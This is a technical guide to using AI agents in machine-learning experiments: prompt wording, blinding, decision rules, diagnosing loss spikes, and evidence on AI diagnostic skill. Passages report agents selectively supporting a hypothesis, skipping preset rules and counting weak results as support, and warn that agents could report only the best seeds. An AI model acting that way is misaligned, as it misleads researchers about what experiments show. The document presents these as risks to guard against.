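The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues would be hard to apply to training experiments with three seeds, because three are too few to subsample usefully. But unlike a political scientist studying an election, a machine learning researcher can often rerun the experiment with new seeds and get data that played no part in choosing the analysis.

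### Choosing the wording and fixing the rule

Neutral wording takes no extra effort and has the most direct support. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the neutral request led to one factual shift in 120 responses, while the honest request led to four, all on the underpowered null. That difference could be chance. Phrasing the request as a question may also help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with matched prompts worded as questions, statements and beliefs, and found almost no sycophancy in the answers to questions. This support is indirect because the prompts were not data analysis tasks.

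For the weight-decay runs, a neutral request might read: "Configuration A ended at 3.280 and configuration B at 3.276, with one seed each. What can we conclude about the difference, and what remains uncertain?" This wording removes the pressure to please, but it doesn't prevent the mistakes that agents make even without that pressure.

A neutral question does little good if a folder name like "improved_weight_decay" tells the agent which result the researcher hopes for. Hiding the names of the conditions, or blinding, prevents this. A script can copy the results into files called A and B in random order, remove the paths and settings, and store the key elsewhere. Allen and Peterson took a similar precaution when they had GPT-5.2 classify their models' responses: they removed anything that revealed the model or the wording of the request. But none of these studies compared blinded agents with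 unblinded ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The best reason to expect a benefit is Zhao and colleagues' finding that strong models can often predict which run will win from a description of the code change. An agent that doesn't know which run has the change can't report that prediction as if it were the experiment's result.

Blinding also hides information the agent needs for other work, such as checking whether the batch size changed too. The researcher can therefore ask for a verdict on the blinded numbers first, then reveal the configurations for diagnosis.

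A decision rule states in advance which results will count as an improvement. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code omitted such a rule in 12 of 20 analyses when told to select favourable results, and that at least 10 of those 12 supported the hypothesis. But their totals imply that at least six of the eight analyses with a rule supported it too, compared with none of the 11 analyses with a rule under the neutral request. Only two of the 20 conclusions written under the instruction to select favourable results quoted a rule fixed in advance, compared with ten under the neutral request. One analysis introduced a more lenient rule after the results were in, and another counted p = 0.10 as support.

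A rule that the agent writes and applies itself is therefore weak protection against a loaded request. The researcher should write the rule and let a script apply it. For the weight-decay question, the researcher could commit to eight new seeds for each configuration, decide that differences below 0.002 don't matter, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the improvement:

| Interval for the improvement | Verdict |
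|---|---|
| Entirely between −0.002 and 0.002 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Entirely above zero, and extending beyond 0.002 | Improvement |
| Entirely below zero, and extending beyond −0.002 | Deterioration |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

The "unresolved" row helps prevent the error that led to the 100% figure, because a wide interval around zero can no longer count as evidence of no effect.

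Preregistration means recording such a plan before the data exist. It is much less effective when researchers can produce the data at will, try several versions in private and register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in studies that use a language model to label data. Under its method, the researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In tests on 20 models, about 73% of the setups that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next. When the three researchers preregistered their own experiment, six of seven such setups did not produce the false effect on the new model.

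New seeds can serve the same purpose in a training experiment, without the wait for a model release. The researcher should write down the seed numbers with the rule and report every seed. Otherwise the agent could run twenty seeds and present the best eight as the planned ones.

Asking separately for the case for and the case against can bring up explanations that a single balanced answer would miss. Using a fresh session for each request, with the same data, keeps one answer from influencing the other. None of these studies tested this pairing as a remedy, and Balani and Panda's figures suggest it has a limit. On the underpowered null, requests to search for significance led to a wrong conclusion every time, and requests for harsh criticism did so 70% of the time. A researcher who read both reports would usually have seen two confident mistakes and no clear statement that the data couldn't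 settle the matter. The two cases are more useful for finding things to check, and the decision rule should determine the conclusion.

Asking for a brutal review to counter an agent's overclaiming can make it reject real effects too. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model asked for one rejected the real effect almost as often as the confounded one, so its disapproval did little to distinguish them. A team that relied on such reviews would throw away real improvements. A narrower request is safer: "List every difference between these two configurations apart from weight decay, and give a command that would test whether each one matters." If there are no other differences, the agent can say so.

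## Finding the cause of a loss spike or a failed run

Some training runs become unstable and never produce a final loss worth comparing. Many faults can cause a spike like the hypothetical one at step 3,100 of the weight-decay run, so finding the cause takes an experiment whose outcome depends on which fault caused the spike.

### Detecting a spike

The loss varies at every step, so the first task is to separate spikes from ordinary noise. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models gives a rule for this in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on an open model with 70 billion parameters:

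z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 · MAD(t))

Here y(t) is the loss at step t, and m(t) is the rolling median of the loss over the most recent 1% of training. MAD(t) is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the losses in that window and m(t). The factor 1.4826 makes MAD(t) comparable to a standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. A step counts as a spike if z is above 5. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six later models from the same team. It applies the same rule and ends a spike once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

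Suppose nine successive losses are 3.30, 3.27, 3.31, 3.28, 3.29, 3.26, 3.30, 3.28 and 3.45. Their median is 3.29. Their distances from it, in order of size, are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.16, so the MAD is 0.01. The last loss therefore has z = 0.16/0.0148 = 10.8, well above the threshold. K2-V2's window covered about 12,500 steps, so a short spike would hardly have changed either median. Holding both fixed here gives these scores for the next few losses:

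| Loss | 3.28 | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 3.29 | 3.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | −0.7 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The spike starts at the loss of 3.45 and counts as over after the three quiet steps at the end. An ordinary z-score for 3.45, based on the mean and standard deviation of the same nine losses, would be only 2.6. A z-score in a window of nine cannot exceed 2.67, because a large outlier also inflates the standard deviation.

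A spike with a high z-score is not necessarily harmful. In the first phase of training K2-Horizon's largest model, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. In one of the worst, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team used the z-score to count spikes and a separate monitor to restart the run. The monitor triggered a restart only after ten consecutive losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2.

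The gradient norm and the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) are also useful clues. Many teams clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its norm exceeds a limit, so anyone reading the log needs to know whether it shows the norm before or after clipping. For K2-Horizon's team, even the unclipped norm predicted spikes only in the last ten steps before they began, when the rise may already have been part of the spike.

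A norm can also drift in a healthy run. K2-V2's parameter norm peaked near step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then fell, and the run ended well. Comparing norms across parts of the model can be more informative. *No Second Run* (2026) describes agents that diagnosed an optimizer problem after the trends in weight and gradient norms diverged between modules.

### Six causes and how to test them

These are typical patterns, and they overlap:

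| Cause | Loss | Gradient norm | Parameter norm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Repeated spikes or early divergence | Rises with the loss | Often grows quickly | Try several rates from one checkpoint |
| Optimizer state out of date | Jumps after a calm stretch, often recovers | Jumps above its recent level | May jump in one layer | Shorten the optimizer's averaging period |
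| Low numerical precision | Looks normal for a long time, then rises | May look normal until late | Often climbs beforehand | Run the suspect part at higher precision |
| Growing attention scores | Diverges, sometimes after a slow rise | Becomes erratic, then jumps | Climbs in the attention layers | Normalise the vectors behind the scores |
| Bad data batch | Jumps at one step | Jumps at the same step | Barely moves | Replay the batch from another checkpoint |
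| Code or hardware fault | Anything from no change to divergence | May jump or become undefined | May jump or drift | Repeat the same steps on another machine |

A learning rate is too high when each update overshoots. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature λ. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the distance grows if λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and ten steps multiply the excess loss by 6.7. If the learning rate is the cause, spikes should become rarer or start later as the rate falls. But a lower rate also reduces the effect of most other faults, so this test is weak by itself.

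Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight:

v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

update = η · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε)

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a slower average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After a run of small gradients, v is small. If the gradients then suddenly grow, m adjusts faster than v, and the updates become too large. Suppose a gradient rises from 1 to 10 and stays at 10, with β₁ at its common setting of 0.9 for m. With β₂ = 0.999, the update peaks at about 5.2 times its normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, v adapts faster and the peak is 1.1 times normal.

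*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) observed this process in a small language model. Before each of seven spikes, v shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly β₂, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) had traced spikes to the same lag in one layer, and warned that too low a β₂ slows learning. The timing of a spike can also point to this cause. In *COPUS* (2026), spikes appeared when the researchers raised the batch size, and with it the learning rate, while v still reflected the old gradients.

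Low precision does damage through rounding. Models often train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is much coarser for large numbers. The model's last layer gives each candidate next token a score, called a logit, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to logits of 2.0 and 2.2 should therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. But near 100, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so both logits become 102 and the difference disappears.

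Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that rounding error precedes what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then permanently gets worse. Adam's uneven step sizes make the average logit drift, and the rounding error grows as it drifts. The researchers trained small models with three levels of precision in the last layer, using five seeds. The least precise runs failed first, runs with the usual mixed precision failed later, and runs with 32-bit precision (FP32) remained stable. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a sudden explosion in loss to biased rounding elsewhere in the model, in a fast implementation of attention.

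Attention sets how much each token draws on the others. It multiplies a "query" vector from one token by a "key" vector from another to get a score, then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If both vectors double in length, the score quadruples. Very large scores put nearly all the weight on one token, and a small change in the vectors can then switch it to another. QK-Norm fixes the scale of queries and keys before they are multiplied. Chen and colleagues used it in every run to rule out very large scores as a cause. Adding QK-Norm to an already trained model changes what the model computes, so a clean test usually requires training from the start.

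To test for a bad batch, the researcher first has to find it. Khan, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSmith*, present a tool that extracts the data used at a given step. They recount that the team behind the OLMo 2 model inspected batches at its spikes and found sequences with repeated phrases. But the batch may only be harmful to a model in a particular state. Replaying it from another checkpoint, and feeding different data to the original checkpoint, separates the two:

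| | Suspect batch | Different batch |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | Spikes | Spikes if the model's state is enough |
| Another checkpoint | Spikes if the batch is enough | Control |

If the spike occurs only when the original batches are run from the original checkpoint, it depends on both. According to Chen and colleagues, the team that trained Google's PaLM found that the same batches did not cause spikes from other checkpoints. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) also attributes spikes to interactions between data and optimizer state. Its team skips the update when a spike appears and mixes the same data back in later.

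A hardware fault can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied machines with real faults and found that during pretraining, the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted away from those on a healthy machine. Some fine-tuning runs did have loss spikes, which in some cases ruined the weights. The faults that cause the largest spikes may not do the most lasting harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected errors into the forward pass and found that errors in queries and keys did more persistent damage, while errors in several other parts caused larger but briefer changes in loss.

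Repeating the same steps on different hardware, with the same random state, directly tests whether a hardware fault caused the problem. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute, which sends one layer's inputs to several devices and looks for the device whose output differs. For a model with N identical layers, the check takes about 1/N of the compute of a training step. A bug in the code would produce the same wrong output on every device, so finding one requires comparing the output with that of a simpler implementation.

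### Why a successful fix does not prove a cause

How far a smooth rerun at a lower learning rate supports blaming the rate depends on how likely that result was under the alternatives:

new odds = old odds × P(result | learning rate at fault) / P(result | bad batch)

A loss spike might come from a high learning rate or a bad batch. If lowering the learning rate would remove the spike 90% of the time when the rate is at fault and 80% of the time when the batch is at fault, success multiplies the odds that the rate is at fault by only about 1.1. Removing the suspect batch and keeping the original learning rate is a better test. If that would remove the spike 90% of the time when the batch is at fault but 20% of the time otherwise, success multiplies the odds that the batch is at fault by 4.5. These probabilities are invented, but a rough guess is often enough to show that a planned test would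 settle little.

Many spikes also end on their own. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports that a 546-billion-parameter model recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen steps, without skipping any data. An agent that intervened during those steps could easily have concluded that its intervention caused the recovery.

Other fixes only postpone the problem. Near step 199,540, K2-Horizon's largest model spiked in five of the six replays that got that far. Rolling back to step 196,000 finally got it past this point, but spikes returned about 320 steps later. Later, the system restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier step worked. Anyone who had watched only the first 100 steps after the first successful rollback would have concluded that the problem was solved.

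*Adam-mini* (2024) reports that raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ reduced loss spikes in a small model, but that its researchers did not fully understand the cause.

In their work on time-bomb spikes, Chen and colleagues separated two possible causes, logit growth and rounding error, by changing the numerical precision. They also tried three other remedies: penalising large logits, re-centring the last layer's weights, and replacing AdamW with a simpler optimizer in that layer. All three prevented the failure, but they reduced both logit growth and rounding error, so their success could not show which of the two mattered. In the FP32 runs, the logits still grew but training remained stable over the period tested, which pointed to rounding error.

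### When skipping 0.2% of tokens removes the spikes

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes, which appear abruptly and then recover. The precision experiments were not about these spikes. In a model with 162 million parameters, the researchers compared each token's loss with losses from the previous 256 steps and excluded extreme outliers from training. Skipping as little as 0.2% of tokens eliminated the major spikes, which seems to show that bad data caused them.

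The researchers rejected that explanation. A few tokens with losses above 100 account for most of a spike's height, so skipping them partly removes the evidence of the spike. For example, if 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 500 and the rest average 3.3, the overall loss is 4.3. Skipping the tokens also made the model learn less well overall, probably because some were merely difficult.

The worst prediction, made at the peak of a spike, suggests that the problem was in the model. The text ended in "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model put nearly all its probability on "ible", and its loss was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss for "ery" fell to 12.7, even though "ery" no longer made sense there. The passage came from the validation set, so the model was failing on ordinary text that it had not trained on.

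The researchers then skipped whole batches whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. New spikes soon followed. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because one or two steps may not have been far enough back. Escaping a bad state in K2-Horizon's training sometimes required going back thousands of steps.

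The most convincing evidence comes from five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair used the same seed and settings, except that only one had adjustable scaling factors in its normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the model at a stable size. All five runs without these factors had fast spikes, and none of the five with them did. If the data alone were enough to cause the spikes, both runs in each pair should have had them.

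These results show that bad data isn't enough to cause a spike by itself, but data can still trigger one. The researchers conclude that the spikes come "not only from data" but also from the weights, the optimizer state or both. They provoked the spikes with unusually high learning rates and acknowledge that the findings may not apply to spikes that occur naturally in larger models.

### Elimination in a chemistry model

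Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, worked through a longer list of suspects. Their MIST models learn chemistry by predicting hidden pieces of molecules written as text. On large datasets, the loss jumped and did not recover, so an unnoticed spike would have wasted the rest of the run. The researchers varied the architecture and settings to test each explanation:

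| Suspect | What they varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | FP32 instead of mixed BF16 | No effect |
| Hardware | Three types of processor, several supercomputers | Spikes on all of them |
| Bad data | Seeds for shuffling the data | Spikes continued, with no molecule to blame |
| Text encoding | Different tokenizers | Spikes continued |
| Initial weights | Smaller random values | No help |
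| Normalization constant | Its size | No apparent effect |
| Learning rate | Much lower values | Spikes stopped, but final loss was worse |
| Weight decay | Higher values | Spikes came later |
| Depth | Fewer than ten layers | No spikes |
| Batch size | Smaller batches | Spikes came earlier |

The results in the first six rows make it unlikely that any one of those possible causes produced the spikes alone. The changes in the last four rows affect the spikes but don't identify a mechanism, because each one alters how large or noisy the updates are, or how they pass through the model.

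The team ended the spikes by lowering β₂, which is 0.997 in the final configuration, and moving normalization before each layer's main calculation. Wadell and colleagues report that both changes proved key when they tested the design choices individually. They suspect that weight matrices in the middle of the network had degraded, because a measure of those matrices became abnormally uniform immediately after a spike, while the attention matrices kept their usual variety. But this uniformity appeared after the spike and could be its result, so the suspected cause is less well established than the fix.

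Like the time-bomb spikes, the MIST spikes were irreversible, came earlier with smaller batches and came later with more weight decay. But FP32 prevented the time-bomb spikes and not the MIST spikes, so an agent that matched the symptoms to the best-known example would have chosen the wrong remedy. The symptoms also vary between projects, since the 2023 work on vision-language models found more spikes with larger batches.

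### Checking a spike and leaving it alone

A team doesn't always need to know the cause of a loss spike. In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a mixture of text, molecules and proteins, and saw several brief spikes in both. The loss returned to its earlier path within a few steps. To look for hidden damage, they compared the validation loss of checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. It was essentially the same on both sides and continued to improve as training went on, so they did not intervene.

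That check was enough to justify continuing the run, but it does not show that the spikes did no harm, because there was no spike-free run to compare with. Pei and colleagues think occasional batches with large gradients caused the spikes, but they did not replay any of those batches to test this, so their explanation is still a guess.

Longer spikes call for more caution. K2-V2's team rolled back long spikes because they had sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, and *Every FLOP Counts* warns that such spikes can push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

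### A checklist for diagnosis

For the spike at step 3,100 in the weight-decay run, the work could go in this order:

1. **Reproduce it from a checkpoint.** Restart from a point before step 3,100 with the same weights, optimizer state, data order and random state, and change nothing. Do this several times to learn how often the spike returns. If it returns in five of six replays, as in the K2-Horizon case, a useless remedy will still appear to work about one time in six. If it never returns, a passing hardware fault becomes more likely.

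2. **Change one factor.** Keep the learning rate and remove the suspect batch, or keep the batch and lower β₂. Restarting without the saved optimizer state counts as a change too, because it clears the very averages that may be at fault.

3. **Predict the outcome before launching.** Write down what each suspected cause implies. If the batch alone is to blame, removing it should end the spike, and inserting it at step 2,000 should produce another. Fix the detection threshold and the number of steps to watch as well, and watch long enough to catch a spike that has only moved.

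4. **Rerun with another seed.** Train with and without the change on each new seed. If half of the unchanged runs spike, a single clean run means little, but five clean runs in a row would happen by luck only 3% of the time. If the changed runs stay clean but several causes still predict that result, report the remedy and list the cause as unknown.

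## Where AI help with diagnosing runs has been reported to work

An agent can carry out every step of that checklist, but deciding what to suspect takes diagnostic skill. Models have diagnosed problems well when the evidence pointed to the fault or a fix took seconds to test. They have done worse when they had to work back from a vague symptom, as someone looking at a loss spike usually must.

The reports vary in how much they prove. In a controlled test, researchers plant a known fault or assign models at random, then compare outcomes. A benchmark scores answers to many cases against known ones. A company report gives a laboratory's figures for its own work. An anecdote describes one case that somebody chose to write up.

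### One planted fault and three possible actions

*Interactive Training*, from October 2025, reports a controlled test in which a language model successfully corrected a learning rate that was set too high. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their ordinary run started at a learning rate of 0.00001 and lowered it steadily to zero. For the test, they set the rate 500 times higher, at 0.005, and switched off the schedule. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini received a text summary of the recent losses, learning rates and step counts, and chose whether to halve, double or keep the learning rate. It recommended a series of reductions and the run recovered, while a run left at the high rate trained poorly.

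This is an easy case because the researchers had planted a single fault and asked the agent only about the setting that was wrong, so it never had to find the cause. Doubling the rate would have made things worse and keeping it would have changed nothing, so halving was the only useful choice. Nine halvings bring 0.005 down to just under 0.00001. Mistakes were also easy to correct, because the agent could undo an extra halving with one doubling and would see the next loss almost at once.

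A fixed rule, such as halving the rate whenever the validation loss rises, might have worked just as well. The researchers compared the agent only with the run left at the high rate, so the test can't show what the language model added.

A wrong diagnosis would also have gone unnoticed in the same setup, since halving the learning rate can smooth out the effects of other faults. The test does show that a model can use a text log to operate a training control during a run. The researchers warn that agents may have seen too few examples of such interventions to make them reliably.

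### Problems that held up OpenAI's own teams

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which reports on the model's abilities and risks, describes a much harder test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The test uses 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from OpenAI's own work. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The card gives only the types of problem, such as a strange training metric, an unexplained drop in performance or a subtle bug.

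The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with the code and the files the run produced. It has to identify and explain the root cause. OpenAI reports pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right in a single attempt.

The model has to explain the cause of the problem, so it gets no credit for just making a symptom disappear. It presumably can't relaunch a run that once filled a large cluster, so it has to work from records. But OpenAI has already done part of the job by noticing that something is wrong and gathering the evidence.

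GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well on this test as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a month earlier. Over the same month, OpenAI's best score rose on PaperBench, where models replicate published AI research, but GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than its predecessor on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. These mixed results don't clearly show that models were getting better at building experiments without getting better at diagnosing them.

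Twenty problems are also too few to detect most improvements. For a sign test to reach significance at the 5% level, a new model would have to solve six problems that the old one missed and fail none that the old one solved, a rise of 30 percentage points.

The test is private, which helps keep the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them, so it has some of the weaknesses of a company report. OpenAI included only bottlenecks that took a team more than a day to solve, so a model could fail nearly all of them and still handle most of the faults that engineers encounter in an ordinary week.

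OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without human help at 79% of run-monitoring tasks. This is consistent with that interpretation, but it is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis. An agent can succeed at monitoring by raising an alarm without identifying the cause. If most monitored runs are healthy, an agent that never raised an alarm would also be right most of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) concludes that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the category that includes OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI equates that threshold with a capable mid-career research engineer. Several generations of models have appeared since, so neither card is a good guide to what current models can diagnose.

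### Working back from a symptom

Newer models have public scores on a related task, finding bugs in distributed systems. These programs run across many machines, as the software for a large training run does. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 such systems, including Ray, which many teams use to spread machine learning work over a cluster.

The agent receives the incident report, any logs or error messages that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently used the developers' fix to mark those blocks for each bug, then resolved their disagreements.

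The main score is block coverage, the share of the correct blocks that the agent's answer reaches. Precision is the share of the blocks in its answer that are correct. Each model tried each bug three times, and a bug counts as unstable if coverage varied by more than 20 points between attempts. These models all used the same simple agent software:

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision | Unstable bugs |
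|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 28% |

The model that rescued the planted run in 2025 ranks last here. Even Astra's answers are best treated as candidates to check, since it names 3.3 blocks on average and more than half of them are wrong. The top scores may understate what AI can do now, because Jiang and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort and stronger models have come out since.

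How well an agent does depends heavily on what the report contains. The researchers grouped the bugs by whether the report named the faulty method (a named unit of code) and whether it included a stack trace, the list of calls in progress when a program crashed. Without a stack trace, the results were:

| What the report names | Bugs | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method | 16 | 82.8% | 94.8% |
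| Neither the faulty method nor its file | 42 | 44.9% | 65.6% |

The newer model narrowed the gap from 38 points to 29. Bugs with vague reports may also be harder in other ways, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A silent training bug resembles the second row at best. Nothing crashes, and the incident report may be only a researcher's remark that the loss is 0.02 higher than it should be. AI will therefore probably do worse on such bugs than it did on distributed systems, unless training code turns out to be much easier to search.

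A misleading clue can do more harm than a missing one. In one case from ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of machines, the fault report focused on how the machines reach agreement. Agents often searched only the folder for that code, but the fault was in its parent folder. A researcher asking about the spike at step 3,100 should supply the observations ("loss rose from 3.4 to 5.0 in one step") and leave out the theory ("the optimizer seems unstable").

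Diagnosing another ZooKeeper case depended on finding one error in one machine's log. The agent opened that log early in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful ones, it searched the log for the word "Exception". In the failed ones, it read particular lines or searched for messages about how the machines elect a leader, and found other, temporary errors instead. An agent could make the same mistake with a training log by reading only the lines around the spike and missing, for example, a drift in the gradient norm that began at step 2,400.

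Jiang and colleagues call the underlying problem tunnel vision, meaning that agents settle on an early explanation and rarely drop it. Their count only partly supports this. In 98 of 124 attempts, the final answer included one of the first two files the agent opened, and 71 of those attempts succeeded. So staying with the first idea was usually right, and it can explain at most 27 of the 44 failures. Most of these attempts used agent software that the main comparison ran only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so newer models may behave differently.

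Repeating the diagnosis catches some errors. Astra missed 27% of the correct blocks on average, but its coverage was unstable on only 12% of bugs, so more than half of its misses must come from bugs on which all three attempts scored about the same. A researcher has good reason to doubt all three sessions if they blame different causes, but sessions that agree may share a mistake.

A wrong diagnosis can also mislead whoever acts on it. In a pilot with six bugs, a second agent trying to repair the code edited the right block in 50% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11% with none and 0% with a poor one. Six bugs are too few to show that a poor diagnosis is worse than none, but the benefit of a good one was large.

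The agents generally had no quick way to check an answer before giving it. Even when they could run the software, they sometimes gave up on testing because they tried to reproduce the whole incident instead of a small part of it. An agent diagnosing a training run would do the same if it asked for a complete rerun when replaying 50 steps from a checkpoint, or comparing one layer's output with that of a simpler implementation, would answer the question.

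### Tasks with and without quick feedback

Quick checks matter for much more than debugging. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested models on both tasks that a program can score and tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of that work. METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at such tasks too. Newer ones such as Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though that bar is apparently lower than being useful to METR.

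In a preliminary evaluation in June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An agent must make such choices well to diagnose a run from a long training log with several odd features. The research-task result is anecdotal, since it comes from one task and a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

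METR's more favourable findings come mostly from scored tasks. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

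For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Finding out why a script is slow is a kind of diagnosis, and timing the script shows whether a fix worked. But the study was a pilot, and because it measured people and models working together, it can't show which of them found the bottlenecks.

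METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic as a whole is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Overall progress could speed up because agents debug better, but also because they write code faster or run more experiments.

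According to Newsroom America, OpenAI similarly found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Those tasks are both easier and more verifiable, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

A likely reason for the pattern is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. In diagnosing a training run, a program can easily check that a spike has gone, but not that the stated cause was right. A model trained only to make the spike go away would be rewarded for halving the learning rate whenever that worked, even if the fault lay elsewhere.

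Quick feedback can also make a poor diagnostician look like a good one. Suppose a spike has six equally likely causes, each with a reliable test. An agent that tries the tests in random order will need 3.5 on average to find the cause. If each test takes five minutes, that is under 20 minutes. If each takes two days, it is a week. An agent's record on small, fast runs may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do on a large one, where testing causes in a poor order can add days.

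### What the successes have in common

Some cases may have gone well because the fault was visible in text, a fix was easy to test, or the fault was of a familiar kind. The last two columns are partly guesswork, since published accounts often omit these details.

| Case | Evidence | Outcome | Fault visible in text | Cheap test of a fix | Familiar fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and the high learning rate | Controlled test | Run recovered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
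| Speeding up a fine-tuning script | Controlled test, pilot | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Distributed systems, faulty method named | Benchmark | 94.8% coverage | Yes | Usually not | Mixed |
| Distributed systems, no faulty code named | Benchmark | 65.6% coverage | Partly | Usually not | Mixed |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Company's private benchmark | No gain over the previous model | Mixed | Probably not | Often not |
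| Monitoring runs at OpenAI | Company estimate | 79% success | Mixed | Unclear | Probably |
| Optimizer fault in *No Second Run* | Anecdote | Agents found it | Yes, in the norms | Unclear | Unclear |
| Rewards replaced by zeros | Anecdote | Agent missed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best-supported factor in successful diagnosis is whether the fault is visible in text, because the same model did much better on distributed systems when the report named the faulty method. Having a quick test probably helps too, but the tasks that had one were also easier in other ways.

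The hardest factor to judge is the model's familiarity with the bugs. Jiang and colleagues took 66 reports that named neither the faulty file nor the faulty function, and asked for a diagnosis without showing the code. The answers still included 21% of the faulty functions, compared with 47% when the agent could search the code. Some of that 21% may come from general knowledge of how such systems fail, and some from having seen these public bugs in training data. General knowledge would be much more useful for diagnosing a new fault in a private training run.

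The zeroed rewards in Trehan and Chopra's attempts to produce papers automatically show that these features are not enough. Printing a few rewards would have exposed the bug, but the agent never recognised the run as anomalous, so it never began to diagnose it. Prime Intellect's weaker speedrun agents made a related mistake when they blamed an idea for crashes in their own code.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A and the distributed-systems benchmark both start after somebody has reported a problem, so neither measures whether an agent would notice one. They also leave hardware faults largely untested, and being good at searching code doesn't help an agent much when the code is correct and one processor returns wrong numbers. In failed reinforcement learning runs, a low reward may mean a bug, a bad setting or a hard task, and the few anecdotes available aren't enough to estimate how often agents confuse these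 causes.

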